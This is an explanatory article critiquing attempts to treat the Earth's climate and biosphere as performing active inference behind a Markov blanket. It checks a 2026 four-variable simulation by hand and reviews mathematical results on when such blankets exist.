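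The assignment has enough active and internal states for such a map if the greenhouse effect and albedo count as two active states and temperature as only one state, and if the metabolic rates include at least two, such as photosynthesis and respiration. A single total for the biosphere's metabolism would make the map fail if it took the same value for different blanket states. This could easily happen, because plants tend to grow faster both in warmer air and in air with more carbon dioxide, so cool air rich in the gas and warmer air with less of it might produce the same total.

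Montgomery and Hipólito quote Rubin and colleagues' claim that the climate can "be interpreted as an anticipatory system". The biologist Robert Rosen used this term for a system that acts now on a model's predictions about the future. Nothing in the loop above acts on predictions. The ocean responds late to sunlight and life responds to the ocean, so the biosphere's "information" about the Sun is always old. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' terms, this is mere active inference, like that of the pendulums.

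The same description would suit a planet without life. Rain containing dissolved carbon dioxide slowly dissolves rock and carries the carbon to the sea floor. This reaction runs faster when it is warm, so it regulates temperature over hundreds of thousands of years. If the rate at which rock dissolves replaces metabolism in the description, a lifeless Earth also counts as inferring the Sun. This version arguably fits the equations better, because the dissolving of rock, unlike photosynthesis, does not use sunlight directly. The fact that climate variables can be assigned to a Markov blanket therefore does not support the Gaia hypothesis over a purely chemical account of the same stability.

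### Steady states and resilience

The main evidence for Gaia is also hard to reconcile with the steady-state assumption. Montgomery and Hipólito repeat Lovelock and Margulis's point that the temperature has stayed within the range that life needs even though the Sun's output has risen by at least 30% since life began. The steady-state assumption requires the probabilities of different levels of sunlight, as well as of different temperatures, to stay constant. Over 100,000 years the Sun brightens by only about a thousandth of one per cent, so the assumption is reasonable for sunlight, but there is almost no brightening for life to compensate for. Over billions of years there is a lot of brightening to compensate for, but the probabilities are not constant.

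*Earth system resilience through planetary active inference*, a conference abstract by Rubin, Da Costa and Friston (2021), uses the same four roles to define resilience. Random disturbances scatter the climate away from its likely states, a flow brings it back, and resilience is the self-maintenance of this non-equilibrium steady state. The abstract contains no equations or data. Its claim that resilience depends on the Earth having a Markov blanket doesn't follow from the rest, because the stirred coffee also returns to its likely states, whether or not anyone can find a blanket in it.

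This definition also differs from what ecologists call resilience. Ice covered most or all of the Earth at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago. If a planet froze and thawed every few hundred million years indefinitely, the probabilities of its states would be constant over a long enough time, so the frozen periods would be part of its steady state. An ecologist would say that the planet failed to hold its previous state each time it froze.

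### Between the core and space

Montgomery and Hipólito take up the assignment from 2020 and extend it from the climate to the whole biosphere. Following Lovelock, they define the biosphere as a shell that extends from about 100 miles below the Earth's surface, where rock meets magma, to about 100 miles above the surface. It includes rock, soil, water and air, which they compare to the shell of a snail. Its surroundings are the molten interior below and the rest of the cosmos above. The mathematics allows a blanket to have two separate parts like this.

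They acknowledge that the biosphere is hard to separate from everything else, since it depends on the cosmos and is continuous with it. They answer that a statistical boundary can be useful without being a real division, just as people distinguish countries from continents without supposing that they are truly separable. This is a reasonable defence of drawing a boundary, but a line on a map doesn't establish the conditional independence that they say distinguishes Gaia from its surroundings.

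Their internal states are the "geophysiological processes" of the biosphere, the living and non-living processes that they think regulate it. The external states include the core, the outer atmosphere and other planets. The sensory states include tides, volcanoes, meteor impacts, climate and the composition of the atmosphere. Including volcanoes makes sense because solar radiation alone doesn't account for the climate, which volcanic carbon dioxide also changes. The active states include the Earth's gravity, its magnetic field and the radiation it emits.

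The list contradicts the definitions. The magnetic field arises in the molten outer core, which they count as external, so an external state directly changes an active one. Most of the Earth's gravity likewise comes from the mass beneath the shell. The composition of the atmosphere can't be a sensory state either, because plants and microbes change it directly. Montgomery and Hipólito later treat greenhouse levels as active, but carbon dioxide determines much of the greenhouse effect and is also part of the atmosphere's composition, so they have counted it as both sensory and active. A calculation would have exposed this conflict, which is easy to miss in a verbal list.

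### Human inaction as an imbalance

Montgomery and Hipólito use the framework mainly to explain why people do so little about climate change. In their reading of the free-energy principle, living things preserve themselves by acting on information about threats. Humans know that greenhouse gas emissions threaten them but continue to emit. Montgomery and Hipólito conclude that the human species is unwell, with its sensory and active states out of balance, rather than treating this behavior as evidence against the principle. They call the condition "biophilia deficiency syndrome", after the biologist E. O. Wilson's word for an inborn human attachment to other living things.

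They describe the illness in two ways. In one, the internal states are in an echo chamber, insulated from information that demands action. In the other, they compare society to a patient with Parkinson's disease. On the active-inference account, the patient fails to move because the brain gives too much weight to evidence that the body is still. Similarly, society can't ignore the evidence that it isn't acting, so it continues not to act. The two faults have different remedies. People would have to give more weight to news about the climate in the first case, and less weight to evidence of their own inaction in the second.

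Neither account gives a way to measure an imbalance. The four equations specify which variables influence which, but include no quantity for the balance between sensory and active states. Under this explanation, a society that cut its emissions would be minimising free energy and one that didn't would be ill, so no behaviour could count against it. A simpler explanation for inaction is that each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with all the others, so it has a reason to wait for them to act even if they all understand the danger perfectly.

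The diagnosis also depends on which system is said to be harmed. Montgomery and Hipólito treat humans as one of many systems nested inside Gaia, and they warn of the end of human life as we know it. But a hotter planet could be disastrous for people and still have a thriving biosphere, as Earth did in warmer periods of the past, so damage at one level does not necessarily mean that regulation has failed at the level above.

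When they explain the principle, they also wrongly treat free energy as the part of a system's energy that isn't available for useful work. In thermodynamics it is the part that is available, and neither part is the variational free energy of the theory. The error makes it look as though a planet that resists disorder must be minimising variational free energy.

### Gaia as a perspective

Critics have called the Gaia hypothesis both false and unfalsifiable. Montgomery and Hipólito reply that it can't be both, and that it is neither, because it is a perspective. When two people meet in the street, each treats the other as one living being, although each is also a community of some 40 trillion microorganisms. Neither description is more correct, but the first is usually more useful. They say that Gaia, like Newtonian physics and psychoanalysis, is a framework to judge by its parsimony, coherence,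 and power to explain things and produce new facts, and that at worst it is unpragmatic.

Rubin and his co-authors seem to intend a stronger claim than this. *Future climates* ends its abstract with a claim of planetary autopoiesis, or self-production, the process by which a cell makes the membrane and machinery that keep it going. *Beyond planetary-scale feedback self-regulation* (Rubin, Veloz and Maldonado, 2021) calls Gaia an autopoietic system outright. This claim is about the Earth itself and could be wrong.

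The pragmatic view is easier to defend, but it doesn't protect all of Montgomery and Hipólito's claims from testing. They also hold that life keeps its surroundings habitable, which is an empirical claim whatever the framework is called. Frameworks can be tested too, as when astronomers found that Newtonian physics gave the wrong orbit for Mercury.

It is also unclear whether the Markov blanket passes Montgomery and Hipólito's own test. They suggest that schools connect students with their local environment and teach them about fungi. These may be good ideas, but nobody needs a partition into four kinds of state to arrive at them. Daisyworld is a strong competitor on parsimony. Montgomery and Hipólito cite later work showing that competition between the daisies is enough to explain the regulation there, at least on some timescales, without a higher-level principle. Daisyworld also makes a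 definite prediction that the daisies die and the temperature jumps once the sun brightens past a threshold.

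## The 2026 simulation of planetary active inference

Daisyworld makes definite predictions because Watson and Lovelock wrote down how fast a daisy grows at each temperature. A Markov blanket model can do the same only if someone chooses functions for the climate as well as roles for its variables. Rubin and colleagues published such a model in *Scientific Reports* in August 2026. It represents the whole Earth with four quantities, and they report that its biosphere tracks the sunlight the planet absorbs closely enough to count as inferring it. The equations are short, so a reader can check many of the results by hand.

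### Four equations for a planet

The climate part comes from a master's thesis at the University of Copenhagen. Nielsen (2008), in *Conceptual Modelling of Climate-Biosphere Interactions over Geological Time*, asked whether life would still steady the climate, as it does in Daisyworld, if it acted through carbon dioxide instead of the colour of daisies. His three variables are the average surface temperature *T* in kelvins, the total biomass *M* as a fraction of today's, and the share of carbon dioxide in the air, *C*. Rubin and colleagues add noise and a fourth variable, the net incoming radiation *R*, which is the sunlight left after the planet has reflected some of it away:

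$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot T &= \tfrac{1}{h}\Big[R - A_0 - B_0\,(T - 273.15) + A_C \ln\tfrac{C}{C_0}\Big] + \omega_T \\
\dot M &= \big[(M_{\max} - M)\,U(T) - 1\big]\,M + \omega_M \\
\dot C &= \tfrac{1}{m}\Big[V - W(T)\,\big(\tfrac{C}{C_0}\big)^{0.4}(1 + \Omega M) - b\,M\Big] + \omega_C \\
\dot R &= \gamma\,\big[g(T) - R\big] + \omega_R
\end{aligned}
$$

The temperature equation is an energy budget. The planet gains *R* and loses about 210 watts per square metre to space at 0 °C, plus 1.9 watts per square metre for each degree above that. Carbon dioxide above the pre-industrial level *C*₀ (280 parts per million) reduces the loss. The heat capacity *h*, mostly the ocean's, is about 380 watt-years per square metre per degree, so the temperature changes slowly.

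Biomass grows until it runs out of room and dies at a constant rate. Its growth rate *U*(*T*) is a bell curve that peaks at 25 °C, and life can persist only between 0 and 50 °C.

Volcanoes supply carbon dioxide at a constant rate *V*, and two processes remove it. The first is rock weathering, which speeds up with warmth, carbon dioxide and plants, whose roots help break up the rock. The factor Ω sets how much the plants help. The second is the burial of dead organic matter, in proportion to the biomass. The constant *m* is the size of the atmosphere.

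Radiation moves towards *g*(*T*), the sunlight that an Earth at temperature *T* would absorb:

$$g(T) = \frac{S_0}{4}\left(1 - 0.43 + 0.16 \tanh\left[\pi\,\frac{T - 278.15}{15}\right]\right)$$

*S*₀ is the solar constant, the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, here 1,370 watts per square metre. The bracket accounts for the effect of ice on how much sunlight Earth reflects. A frozen Earth reflects 59% and an ice-free one 27%, with the change centred on 5 °C. The rate γ is 10 per year, so *R* closes most of any gap with *g*(*T*) in about five weeks. In Nielsen's model, *R* equals *g*(*T*). The delay and the noise are additions, which Rubin and colleagues call "a mathematical expediency".

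The simulation treats biomass as the internal state, temperature as the sensory state, carbon dioxide as the active state and radiation as the external state. Albedo, which Rubin and colleagues counted among the active states in 2020, is part of the external state here. The equations contain none of the influences that a Markov blanket forbids, but that is because Nielsen kept them simple and left out the direct links that real plants have with sunlight and temperature.

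The four-variable model has only one state of each kind, so it also fails Friston and colleagues' condition on the number of states. Rubin and colleagues therefore look for the synchronisation map numerically instead.

### How they fit the map

They ran the model 100 times for 200,000 simulated years each, in steps of a tenth of a year, and discarded the first 100,000 years of each run to give the system time to settle. The noise is strongest in temperature and biomass. Over one year, if nothing counteracted it, the noise would spread temperature by 0.1 K, biomass by 0.1 (a tenth of the present total), carbon dioxide by 0.1 parts per million and radiation by 0.001 watts per square metre.

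After rescaling each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they sorted the samples into a 150-by-150 grid of temperature and carbon dioxide levels. For each cell, they found the most likely biomass and radiation, using either the most common value or the average. This gave one pair of biomass and radiation values for each combination of blanket states. They fitted a straight line to these pairs by ordinary least squares to estimate the synchronisation map. They then applied the line to the biomass to get the "inferred" radiation, which they compared with the actual radiation at the same moment.

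Their total of 20 million samples seems inconsistent with these settings, since 100 runs of 100,000 years at ten steps a year would give 100 million.

The average correlation between inferred and actual radiation was 0.882. Rubin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the biosphere holds a belief about sunlight and uses carbon dioxide to keep the temperature at the right level.

### Why the temperature comes back

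To test regulation, Rubin and colleagues set the temperature to 320 K (47 °C) in every run, then let it change freely. Biomass dropped and recovered, carbon dioxide fell, and the temperature returned to its previous course after about 750 years. When they started from 290 K, the return took about 500 years. Carbon dioxide took more than 2,500 years to recover in the hot case and had not recovered by the end of the cold case. They conclude that the biosphere resists the disturbance by changing the greenhouse effect.

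The sizes of the effects don't support this. With Nielsen's parameter values and the changed albedo, the equations settle at about 293 K (20 °C) and 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide. At 320 K the planet is 27 degrees too hot and loses an extra 1.9 × 27, or about 51, watts per square metre to space. With a heat capacity of 380 watt-years, the excess shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every 200 years, and less than 1 K remains after 750. This matches the reported recovery without any change in carbon dioxide. By the third equation, carbon dioxide falls by roughly 5 parts per million over the same period, which lowers the temperature by less than 0.1 K, so a dead planet with the same ocean and heat loss would have cooled just as fast.

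Life counteracts warming somewhat more over longer periods. If the planet warms by one degree and stays there until carbon dioxide has adjusted, which takes around 12,000 years, heat loss rises by 1.9 watts per square metre directly and by another 0.33 because warm rock weathers faster. The extra biomass adds 0.09, and melting ice offsets about the same amount. Above 25 °C, the contribution of life changes sign because further warming kills plants and slows the removal of carbon dioxide.

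This is consistent with Nielsen's thesis, which concludes that the model does not support a biological stabilisation of climate and suggests instead that life may have caused one of the extreme glaciations. Life in the model removes a greenhouse gas, and if it removes enough, the planet freezes. Rubin and colleagues mention this implication of the model they adopted. For them, the regulation is the planet's return to a steady state, which happens in the model whether or not its biosphere contributes much.

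Life plays a much larger part in another simple model, by Ditlevsen (2010), who had supervised Nielsen's thesis. *Life as a greenhouse climate regulator through Earth's history* models carbon dioxide, methane and oxygen together. In the model, the biosphere keeps the surface near 280 K from about 3.5 billion years ago, and fails to do so only when the Sun is 49% brighter than today. Ditlevsen concludes that life regulates temperature more strongly than weathering does, but he assumes that weathering does not speed up with warmth. This removes the feedback that would stabilise the temperature of a lifeless planet, so the comparison favours life. The model also leaves out the feedback from ice. How much life regulates the climate in models this small depends heavily on what the modeller includes.

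### Radiation that follows temperature

The claim about knowing depends on what there is to know. In this model, the answer is almost nothing beyond the temperature, and the arithmetic of the simulation makes this easy to see. The computer updates radiation every tenth of a year by adding a tenth of its rate of change, and the rate constant is 10:

$$R_{\text{next}} = R + 0.1 \times 10 \times \big[g(T) - R\big] + 0.0003\,\xi = g(T) + 0.0003\,\xi$$

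Here ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. The old value of *R* cancels, so radiation at each step equals a fixed function of the temperature one step earlier, plus noise of 0.0003 watts per square metre.

Whether that noise is large depends on how much radiation varies otherwise. The temperature has a standard deviation of about 1 K. At 20 °C there is little ice left to melt, so a warm spell barely changes how much light the planet absorbs, and *R* has a standard deviation of about 0.11 watts per square metre around an average of 250. This is more than 300 times the noise. The one-step delay matters a little more than the noise, because the temperature can move by 0.03 K in that time, but this shifts *R* by only 0.003 watts per square metre. The current temperature accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in radiation. Solving the fourth equation exactly, without the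 computer's time step, gives nearly the same answer.

Any quantity that follows temperature will also follow radiation. Biomass follows temperature because temperature is the only external variable that affects its growth rate. A thermometer reading converted to radiation with a table would track radiation better than biomass does.

Rubin and colleagues could fairly reply that this is how a synchronisation map should work, since the blanket is supposed to carry the whole connection. But the direction of influence is odd. An organism's senses are useful because something outside changes them. Here the temperature varies mainly because of its own noise, and radiation then changes as ice melts or spreads, so the biosphere "infers" an effect of the temperature much more than a cause of it.

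A Sun that varied on its own would make a better test, but *S*₀ stays constant within each run. Adding the Sun's eleven-year cycle would change the model's temperature by only about a thousandth of a degree, which random variation of a whole degree would hide. A lasting 1% brightening, however, would warm the planet by just over 1 K and raise the biomass slightly, so one could infer the Sun's brightness from a long enough average of the biomass.

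### What the controls remove

Rubin and colleagues describe two "falsification" controls. In one, they held biomass constant. In the other, they let it vary at random, neither affecting the climate nor being affected by it. Tracking failed in both, with a correlation of 0.001 in the second. They conclude that the inference depends on life being coupled to the carbon cycle.

Both controls were almost bound to give the results they did. A constant correlates with nothing, and two quantities that do not influence each other and share no causes will have a correlation near zero in a long run. The second control also removes two links at once, the effect of temperature on biomass and the effect of biomass on carbon dioxide. Only the latter is action, so the control can't show whether tracking needs action.

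Another of their experiments separates the two by deleting both terms through which biomass removes carbon dioxide, while leaving its response to temperature unchanged. This biosphere can sense but not act, and the correlation was still 0.742. The table lists their reported correlations alongside the average temperature at which each version settles, calculated from the equations with Nielsen's parameter values.

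| Version of the model | Reported correlation | Calculated average temperature | Effect of warming on biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.882 | 20 °C | Rises |
| Weathering in proportion to carbon dioxide | 0.860 | 20 °C | Rises |
| No burial of organic matter | 0.835 | 21 °C | Rises |
| Plants do not speed up weathering | 0.682 | 31 °C | Falls |
| Neither burial nor help with weathering | 0.742 | 32 °C | Falls |
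| Biomass independent of everything | 0.001 | 32 °C | None |

Rubin and colleagues do not count the 0.742 as the same active inference relation because the slope of the fitted map had reversed, to −4.29, and the prediction was worse. They accept that a map exists mathematically. The slope also reversed in the run where plants no longer sped up weathering.

Both reversals occur because plants no longer help remove carbon dioxide, which builds up until the planet is more than ten degrees warmer, well past the 25 °C at which biomass peaks. Extra warmth then lowers biomass, whereas in the original it increased biomass. Radiation still rises with temperature, so biomass and radiation now move in opposite directions. A decreasing relationship carries as much information as an increasing one. The direction would matter for regulation if plants removed carbon dioxide, because plants that die back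 in the heat remove less of it, but in this run they remove none.

The worse prediction also has a physical explanation. At 32 °C there is practically no ice, and radiation varies with temperature by only about 0.0006 watts per square metre. The noise of 0.0003 is half as large as that variation.

The slope of −4.29 also raises a question about the main result. Both variables have a standard deviation of 1, so when radiation moves by one standard deviation, the most likely biomass moves by less than a quarter of one. The rest of the variation in biomass is noise. The original model is similarly noisy. Its random kicks give biomass a standard deviation of about 0.03, whereas a degree of warming raises biomass by only 0.007. By this calculation, the correlation between biomass and temperature at a single moment would be only about 0.2.

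A correlation of 0.882 must therefore come from something steadier than the raw biomass. It could come from a 100-year running average of biomass, which would correlate with temperature at about 0.9 and which Rubin and colleagues plot alongside the raw values. Or they may have used the most likely biomass for the current temperature and carbon dioxide, as they describe doing in a larger version of the model. In that case, the inferred radiation depends on the blanket variables and not on the actual biomass. Their public code would show which method they used. Either way, their remark that internal states seem to track sudden changes "momentarily" is hard to reconcile with biomass this noisy.

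### How bright the Sun can be

The synchronisation map exists only for some values of the solar constant. Rubin and colleagues give the limits as 1,340 and 1,610 watts per square metre in their results, and as 1,310 and 1,600 in their discussion. The sweeps described in their methods run from 1,400 to 1,650 and from 1,360 to 1,380, so they include neither of the lower limits. The plotted curve uses a single run at each value.

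Within the range, the correlation rises as the solar constant is lowered to 1,340 and changes irregularly as it is raised. Separate runs give similar results. Lowering the constant to 1,360, close to the modern measured value, worsens neither the tracking nor the recovery from 320 K, while raising it to 1,507 weakens the tracking and makes the recovery slower and more erratic.

The link through temperature explains much of this. A cooler planet has more ice, so radiation depends more strongly on temperature, and biomass is on a steeper part of its bell curve. At about 1,430 watts per square metre, the average temperature reaches 25 °C, the peak of the curve, where a small change in temperature hardly changes biomass. Tracking should be poor there and should return with the opposite slope on the other side of the peak.

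The limits roughly match the thresholds at which the planet stops being habitable in the equations. Below about 1,290 the warm state disappears and ice takes over, and above about 1,640 the biosphere dies of heat. Random fluctuations would tip the planet out of its habitable state somewhat before it reached either threshold, which is consistent with the reported range.

Rubin and colleagues compare this range with the span from an early microbial biosphere to one about 1.5 billion years in the future. The future end is reasonable, since they expect the solar constant to reach at least 1,576 by then, but the early end is too high. By their own figures, the Sun was only 76–83% as intense in the Archean, the period of the first known microbes, and 83% of 1,370 is about 1,140. A constant of 1,310 corresponds to roughly half a billion years ago. The range in which the model works therefore excludes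 the faint young Sun, which is the main reason for thinking that something has regulated the Earth.

### Larger versions

The four-variable result might be a quirk of a very small model, so Rubin and colleagues also tried larger ones. One has two kinds of biomass with different preferred temperatures. Its fitted line accounted for 82% of the variation in the most likely radiation, and in a representative run the correlation between inferred and actual radiation was 0.951. Since both kinds of biomass respond to the same temperature, this mostly shows that two temperature-sensitive variables can track radiation better than one.

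The other version, with seven variables, is a harder test. It splits temperature, biomass and radiation into high and low latitudes, which share one atmosphere. Inferred radiation tracked actual radiation weakly at low latitudes, so the researchers varied the preferred temperature of each biosphere, with three values for high latitudes and five for low. In what they call the most balanced case, the correlation was 0.412 at high latitudes and 0.148 at low ones. Squared, these correlations mean that inferred radiation accounts for about 17% of the variation in actual radiation at high latitudes and 2% at low ones.

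The fitted line still scored 0.832 in this version, despite the weaker correlations. The score measures how well the line fits the most likely values for each combination of blanket states, whereas the correlations compare the inferred and actual histories. A line can fit typical values well and still be of little use at any particular time, so the correlations are the relevant figures for a claim that the biosphere infers its surroundings as they change. Rubin and colleagues describe the inference as weaker here but "still demonstrable", and conclude that it is not an artefact of the four-variable model. That may hold for the high latitudes, but at low latitudes there is hardly any sign of inference, even after a search for better settings.

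The pattern would also be expected if the tracking depends on ice. Warm regions have little ice, so temperature there would be a weaker indicator of absorbed sunlight. Running the seven-variable model with a fixed albedo in each region would test this.

### A fitted variance and the stated limits

Rubin and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is ordinary synchronisation, like that between two clocks on the same beam. They answer that their model goes further because it estimates both the most likely radiation value and its uncertainty. A second linear function converts biomass into a variance, so biomass represents a bell curve of possible radiation values, as the theory requires of a belief.

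But anyone can fit a spread to two quantities that vary together. A fisherman who records the tide against the position of the Moon could fit one line to the average tide at each position and another to the scatter around it, even though the tide has no beliefs about the Moon. The variance would mean more if the model used it, since in active inference an agent's uncertainty affects how much weight it gives to new evidence and what it does next. In this model, carbon dioxide responds to the amount of biomass and no equation contains the variance, so the simulated planet would behave the same way even if the line fitted to the variance were completely wrong.

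The argument for reading the variance off the biomass also has a gap. Rubin and colleagues say that the map from blanket states to the most likely biomass is injective, meaning that no two combinations of temperature and carbon dioxide give the same most likely biomass. But biomass responds only to temperature, so air with 170 parts per million of carbon dioxide and air with 190 give the same value at the same temperature. Two temperatures equally far above and below 25 °C, where biomass peaks, also give the same value. The first problem doesn't affect the estimate of the most likely radiation, because radiation doesn't depend on carbon dioxide either. Because of the second, the estimate works only while the planet stays on one side of the peak.

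They are more cautious about the model as a whole, which they call heuristic and exploratory and offer as a proof of concept. It leaves out clouds, ocean circulation and food webs, keeps volcanic output constant, and does not divide carbon dioxide between air and sea. They say the result depends on how one partitions the system, and in particular on how biomass and radiation are coupled. They leave for later the case in which radiation responds to temperature without delay.

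They leave open whether the result extends to geological time, because plate tectonics and weathering have changed so much. They suggest that long records may not be necessary, because the system returns to its most likely states often enough for a short record to reveal the map. This reasoning holds only while the system stays in one steady state.

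## Mathematical results on when a Markov blanket exists

The 2026 model has sparse coupling, but two variables can be statistically dependent even if neither acts on the other. Friston's early papers assumed that sparse coupling produces a Markov blanket. Since 2020, critics and defenders have examined this assumption, along with the assumptions that having a blanket amounts to performing inference and that the system has a steady state.

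### How a lag creates dependence

Suppose a river runs between a marsh and a pond. Both fill when the river is high and drain when it is low, and both lag behind it. No water passes between them, and they are too small to affect the river. Let *b*, *x* and *y* be the heights of the river, marsh and pond above their normal levels:

$$\dot b = -b + \omega_b, \qquad \dot x = -x + c\,b + \omega_x, \qquad \dot y = -y + c\,b + \omega_y$$

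The constant *c* sets how strongly the river drives the other two, and the noise is scaled so that each level would have a standard deviation of 1 on its own. If the river flooded last week and has since fallen back to normal, the marsh and the pond are both still high. Someone who sees a normal river and a high marsh should therefore expect a high pond. The river's present level doesn't screen the marsh and pond off from each other, because both still reflect its past. Their partial correlation given the river's present level is *c*²/(4 + *c*²), which is 0.2 when *c* is 1 and 0.06 when *c* is 0.5.

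This lag is an example of the circulating flow in the theory. On a graph of river level against pond level, a flood traces a loop, because the river rises first and falls first. The loops always run in the same direction. For linear systems, one equation relates the circulation to the dependence:

$$J = (Q - \Gamma)\,H$$

*J* is the table of direct influences, Γ is the strength of the noise and *Q* is the circulation. *H* is the inverse of the covariance matrix, in which a zero means conditional independence. Without circulation, *J* is −Γ*H*, so a zero in *J* is also a zero in *H*. With circulation, a zero in *J* can be the sum of two terms that cancel. In the river example with *c* = 1 and Γ = 1, the entry for marsh and pond is

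$$0 = J_{xy} = Q_{xb}H_{by} - H_{xy}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H_{xy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = -\tfrac{1}{6}$$

If the marsh and pond affected the river exactly as strongly as it affected them, and *c* was small enough for a steady state to exist, the loops would disappear. *H* would then have a zero in its marsh-pond entry, and the river would be a perfect blanket.

### How narrow the qualifying range is

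*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, shows with two examples that sparse coupling does not guarantee a Markov blanket and that a Markov blanket does not require sparse coupling. The first example has four variables, one of each kind. Every influence that sparse coupling permits has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden ones are absent. A blanket would require the entry of *H* for the internal and external states to be zero, but it is −12/85, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.15. In the second example, all four forbidden influences are present at a strength of about −0.08, and the blanket is exact.

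A single counterexample doesn't show how common such failures are. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems with weak influences between variables. They found that sparse coupling does give a blanket if one keeps only terms proportional to the strength of the influences. The next terms, which are proportional to the products of two strengths, generally break it. With one variable of each kind and noise of strength 1, the entry is

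$$H_{\eta\mu} \approx -\tfrac{1}{4}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s} + C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}\right)$$

Here *C* with subscripts η*s* is the strength of the sensory state's influence on the external state, and the other coefficients follow the same pattern. Each product involves one blanket variable that drives both the external and internal states, as the river drives the marsh and the pond. The products can cancel each other at particular strengths. They also vanish if influence runs in a single loop from external to sensory to internal to active and back, but stronger influences generally break the blanket in that case too. Halving all the strengths reduces the leak to about a quarter, so a weakly coupled system can have a nearly perfect blanket.

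The argument also needs the circulation not to link the two sides. To a first approximation, the circulation between two variables is half the difference between their influences on each other, so it vanishes only if they influence each other equally. Under sparse coupling, active states can change external ones but external states can't directly change active ones, so their influences can be equal only if both are zero. The same goes for the sensory and internal states. This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states, with equal influence in both directions at each link. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai also arrive at a chain by an exact argument, and question whether "sensory" and "active" still mean anything in it, since the sensory states no longer directly influence the internal ones.

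Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in a very narrow range of linear systems. They think living things are unlikely to be in that range, because an organism and its surroundings act on each other unequally.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that sparse coupling is not enough in general and work out what else it takes. For systems whose steady state is a joint normal distribution and whose circulation does not cross between the two sides, the blanket exists exactly when

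$$Q_{\eta s}\,H_{s\mu} = 0$$

The leak therefore requires both circulation between external and sensory states and a remaining dependence between sensory and internal states. Without circulation between different kinds of state, sparse coupling guarantees a blanket. They suggest that in a large system where variables interact only with their neighbours, *Q* and *H* would be mostly zeros, and the product would probably vanish.

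Suppose that there are 1,000 sensory variables, that each external variable circulates with 5 of them, and that each internal variable depends on 5 of them, all chosen at random. A given external variable and internal variable then have about a 98% chance of having no sensory variable in common. But a perfect blanket requires this of every pair, and with 1,000 variables on each side, about 25,000 of the million pairs would share at least one. Real connections aren't random either, and variables on opposite sides of the same stretch of shore are the most likely to share a sensory variable.

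The two groups mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about which systems to count. Heins and Da Costa say whether qualifying systems are rare depends on which systems one expects to find in nature, and they leave the question open. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), another comment on the critique, says that treating the absence of circulating coupling as a general feature of physical systems is not a completely faithful reading of the principle. This reply makes the principle less vulnerable to counterexamples, but it also means one cannot assume that a particular ecosystem qualifies.

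### What one-way sunlight does to the blanket

None of these critics or defenders discuss the climate, but their results apply to it. The Sun warms the Earth, and nothing on Earth affects the Sun. If the external state is the Sun's output, both products in the formula above are zero because no blanket variable drives the Sun, so the one-way influence seems to support the existence of a blanket.

The formula is of limited help because it assumes weak influences and variables that all respond at the same speed. Suppose instead that the Sun's output drifts with a correlation time of about a century, that temperature responds within a year, and that a forest reflects the average temperature over roughly the past ten years. Also suppose that the Sun and the weather contribute equally to the variation in temperature, and that the forest has no effect on the climate. The Sun's output then has a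 correlation of 0.70 with the present temperature and 0.90 with the state of the forest. The partial correlation between the Sun and the forest, given the present temperature, is 0.80, although the forest responds only to temperature.

The leak arises because the forest averages out the weather, which a single temperature reading can't do. These numbers are invented. The leak would be smaller if the Sun varied less than the weather. The 2026 model mostly avoids such a leak because the present temperature almost entirely determines the radiation, so the biomass adds very little information about it.

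A further difficulty is that Heins and Da Costa's argument from locality applies to systems with many variables, each interacting with a few neighbours. A model with one global temperature and one global carbon dioxide level has no such local structure, so whether it has a blanket depends on the particular strengths of a few influences.

### Whether a blanket amounts to inference

Friston argued in 2013 that if a system has both sparse coupling and an exact blanket, its internal states encode a guess *q* about the external states, and its internal and active states move so as to lower the free energy of that guess. He called this the free energy lemma. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai disprove the lemma as stated by constructing linear systems that meet both conditions, but for which no guess that depends only on the internal states gives the right movement.

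They also find a fault in the reasoning for cases where a suitable guess exists. The proof showed that the divergence between the guess and the correct distribution has zero slope with respect to the internal and active states, and concluded that the divergence is at its minimum, and therefore zero. But the slope is zero everywhere, so the divergence is constant with respect to those states, and that constant can be greater than zero. In one of their examples it can be arbitrarily large, so a system can satisfy the lemma while its "belief" is badly wrong.

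Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that the principle applies only where sparse coupling and the blanket both hold. They acknowledge that the early papers did not make this explicit. On the divergence, they distinguish two ways of reading a system as making inferences:

- **Exact inference.** This is the stipulation described in the first section, which makes the divergence zero. It does not specify how the internal states encode the guess.
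- **Approximate inference.** The theorist chooses a form for the guess, such as a bell curve whose centre depends on the internal states. The divergence may then be large, but this doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because the slopes of free energy and surprise are then equal.

The second reading works in a simple case. In the three-variable example from the first section, the outside variable has a standard deviation of 0.6 once the blanket is known. A guess with the right centre and a standard deviation of 1 is too vague, but its divergence is 0.38 for every value of the blanket, so it still gives the right direction of movement. Friston and colleagues concede, however, that nothing guarantees a constant divergence in general. They say they don't claim under the principle that a system settling into a steady state minimises variational free energy, only that one can always describe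 it as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

Their version also differs from the original by encoding the guess in the most likely internal state for each blanket reading instead of the actual internal state. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai agree that their counterexamples don't apply to this version. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so they question whether the internal states still encode anything. In the three-variable example, the blanket explains 64% of the variation in the outside variable. So does the most likely inside value, because it is half the blanket reading. The actual inside value explains only 16%.

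This is true of all perfect blankets, because internal states can never predict the outside better than the blanket does. That is why a thermometer would track radiation better than biomass does in the 2026 model. The forest that averaged the temperature did better than a thermometer, but only because its blanket was imperfect. If an ecosystem's present state reveals more about the Sun than the present temperature and air do, that is evidence that those variables do not form a perfect blanket.

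Aguilera and colleagues show that in linear systems a synchronisation map can exist with or without a blanket. The map depends only on how each side correlates with the blanket variables, so the leaky example in the first section has the same map as the perfect one, multiplication by 1.6. So even if the map that Rubin and colleagues fitted to their simulated planet were perfect, it would not be evidence of a blanket.

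### Averages and a Sun that only brightens

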